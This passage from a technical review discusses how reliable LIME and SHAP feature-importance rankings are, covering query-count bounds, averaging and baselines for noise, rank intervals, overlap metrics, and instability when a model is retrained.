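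No single number of queries is enough in every case. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's weights converge as the number of queries grows, but the number that guarantees a given precision rises with the seventh power of the number of image patches, so doubling the patches multiplies it by at least 128. The corresponding bound in *GLIME* (2023) grows faster, by a factor of at least 16 for every added feature. Both bounds also contain the term e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width, so halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies them by about 160,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and LIME often needs far fewer queries, but they suggest that long inputs and narrow kernels need more than the default.

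*S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many perturbed copies to generate, adding more until repeated runs would probably select the same features. Goldwasser and Hooker adapted this to control the error rate over a list of top features. Their version worked as intended on five datasets, but on two of them it could not verify the order of the top five features.

Repeated fits reduce noise as extra queries do, provided that the analyst averages the signed weights for each input before taking absolute values. Averaging four runs halves the noise. If the analyst took absolute values first, the irrelevant feature would stay at 0.08 regardless of the number of runs.

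With two runs, the analyst can also compute a score without the noise bias by multiplying a feature's weight in the first run by its weight in the second and averaging the products over all inputs. Because the errors in the two runs are independent, the products average zero for an irrelevant feature and 0.0025 for a feature with a weight of ±0.05, which is the square of its weight. This works only if both runs estimate a weight for every feature, since LIME's feature selection step would bias the products.

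A baseline shows how high a score noise alone can produce. The analyst adds a shuffled copy of a real column to the data and removes it before each query to the model, so the model cannot use it and any importance it receives is noise. A shuffled copy is better than random numbers because it has the same distribution as the real column, and so probably about the same amount of noise. The analyst should use the baseline as a threshold rather than subtract it from the other scores. In the equal-noise example, the feature with a weight of 0.05 scored 0.090 and the irrelevant one scored 0.080, so subtracting would leave 0.01 instead of 0.05.

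### Intervals for ranks

A ranked list looks equally certain from top to bottom, so the analyst should report how far each feature's rank could move. One simple way is to resample the rows of the explanation matrix with replacement a thousand times, recompute the ranking each time, and report the range that contains each feature's rank in 95 per cent of the repeats. This needs no new queries to the model, but it covers only the error from the choice of inputs. To include random noise in the interval, the analyst must generate new explanations with new seeds, and even that would not correct the bias from absolute values.

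Goldwasser and Hooker instead ask how many of the top places in a ranking are certain. Their procedure tests whether the first feature is truly more important than all the others, then whether the second is more important than all those below it, and stops at the first failure. In their experiments, its error rate never exceeded the chosen limit. With the limit set at 5 per cent, on SHAP rankings of single predictions from a German credit dataset, the procedure could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the largest group of top features whose order is reliable, and assumes that features are independent near the input.

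Overlap between two lists is easier to calculate but can mislead. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) found that stability scores rose as the lists of top features got longer. Some of that rise occurs because longer lists share more features by chance. Two random choices of 20 features from 25 share 16 on average, an overlap of 80 per cent. The same overlap between the word lists of Mor and colleagues is much stronger evidence of stability, because their words came from a vocabulary of thousands.

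### When the model changes too

Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on stability is about how SHAP rankings change when developers retrain the model. *RoSHAP* (2026) resamples the data to estimate the distribution of each feature's pooled score, and ranks features higher if they are active, strong and stable. Models using only the features it selected predicted about as well as models using all of them. Such a ranking is useful to a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data, but an auditor who has to explain one deployed model wants to know how that model behaves, even if another training run would have produced different behaviour.

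The aims of describing the model and describing the data conflict when the model has learned from noise. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that pooled SHAP can give too much importance to uninformative features with many distinct values, and that a score which penalises unstable importance reduces this. But if the tree model does use such a feature, lowering its score makes the ranking less faithful to the model, even though it describes the data better.

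*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Mean absolute SHAP rankings can then change from one training seed to the next. The paper adds that explanations of single inputs are at least as unstable on average. This holds for the variance of the scores, since the variance of an average cannot exceed the average of the variances. But features do not necessarily swap places more often at single inputs, because that also depends on how far apart their scores are.

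A stable ranking does not guarantee that individual explanations are reliable. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which explains predictions of students' performance, warns that a ranking can stay the same across different splits of the data even if the explanations for individual students are unreliable. In the example above, the irrelevant feature's pooled score barely changes from one set of 10,000 explanations to the next, although its weight for a single input typically changes by more than 0.10 between runs.
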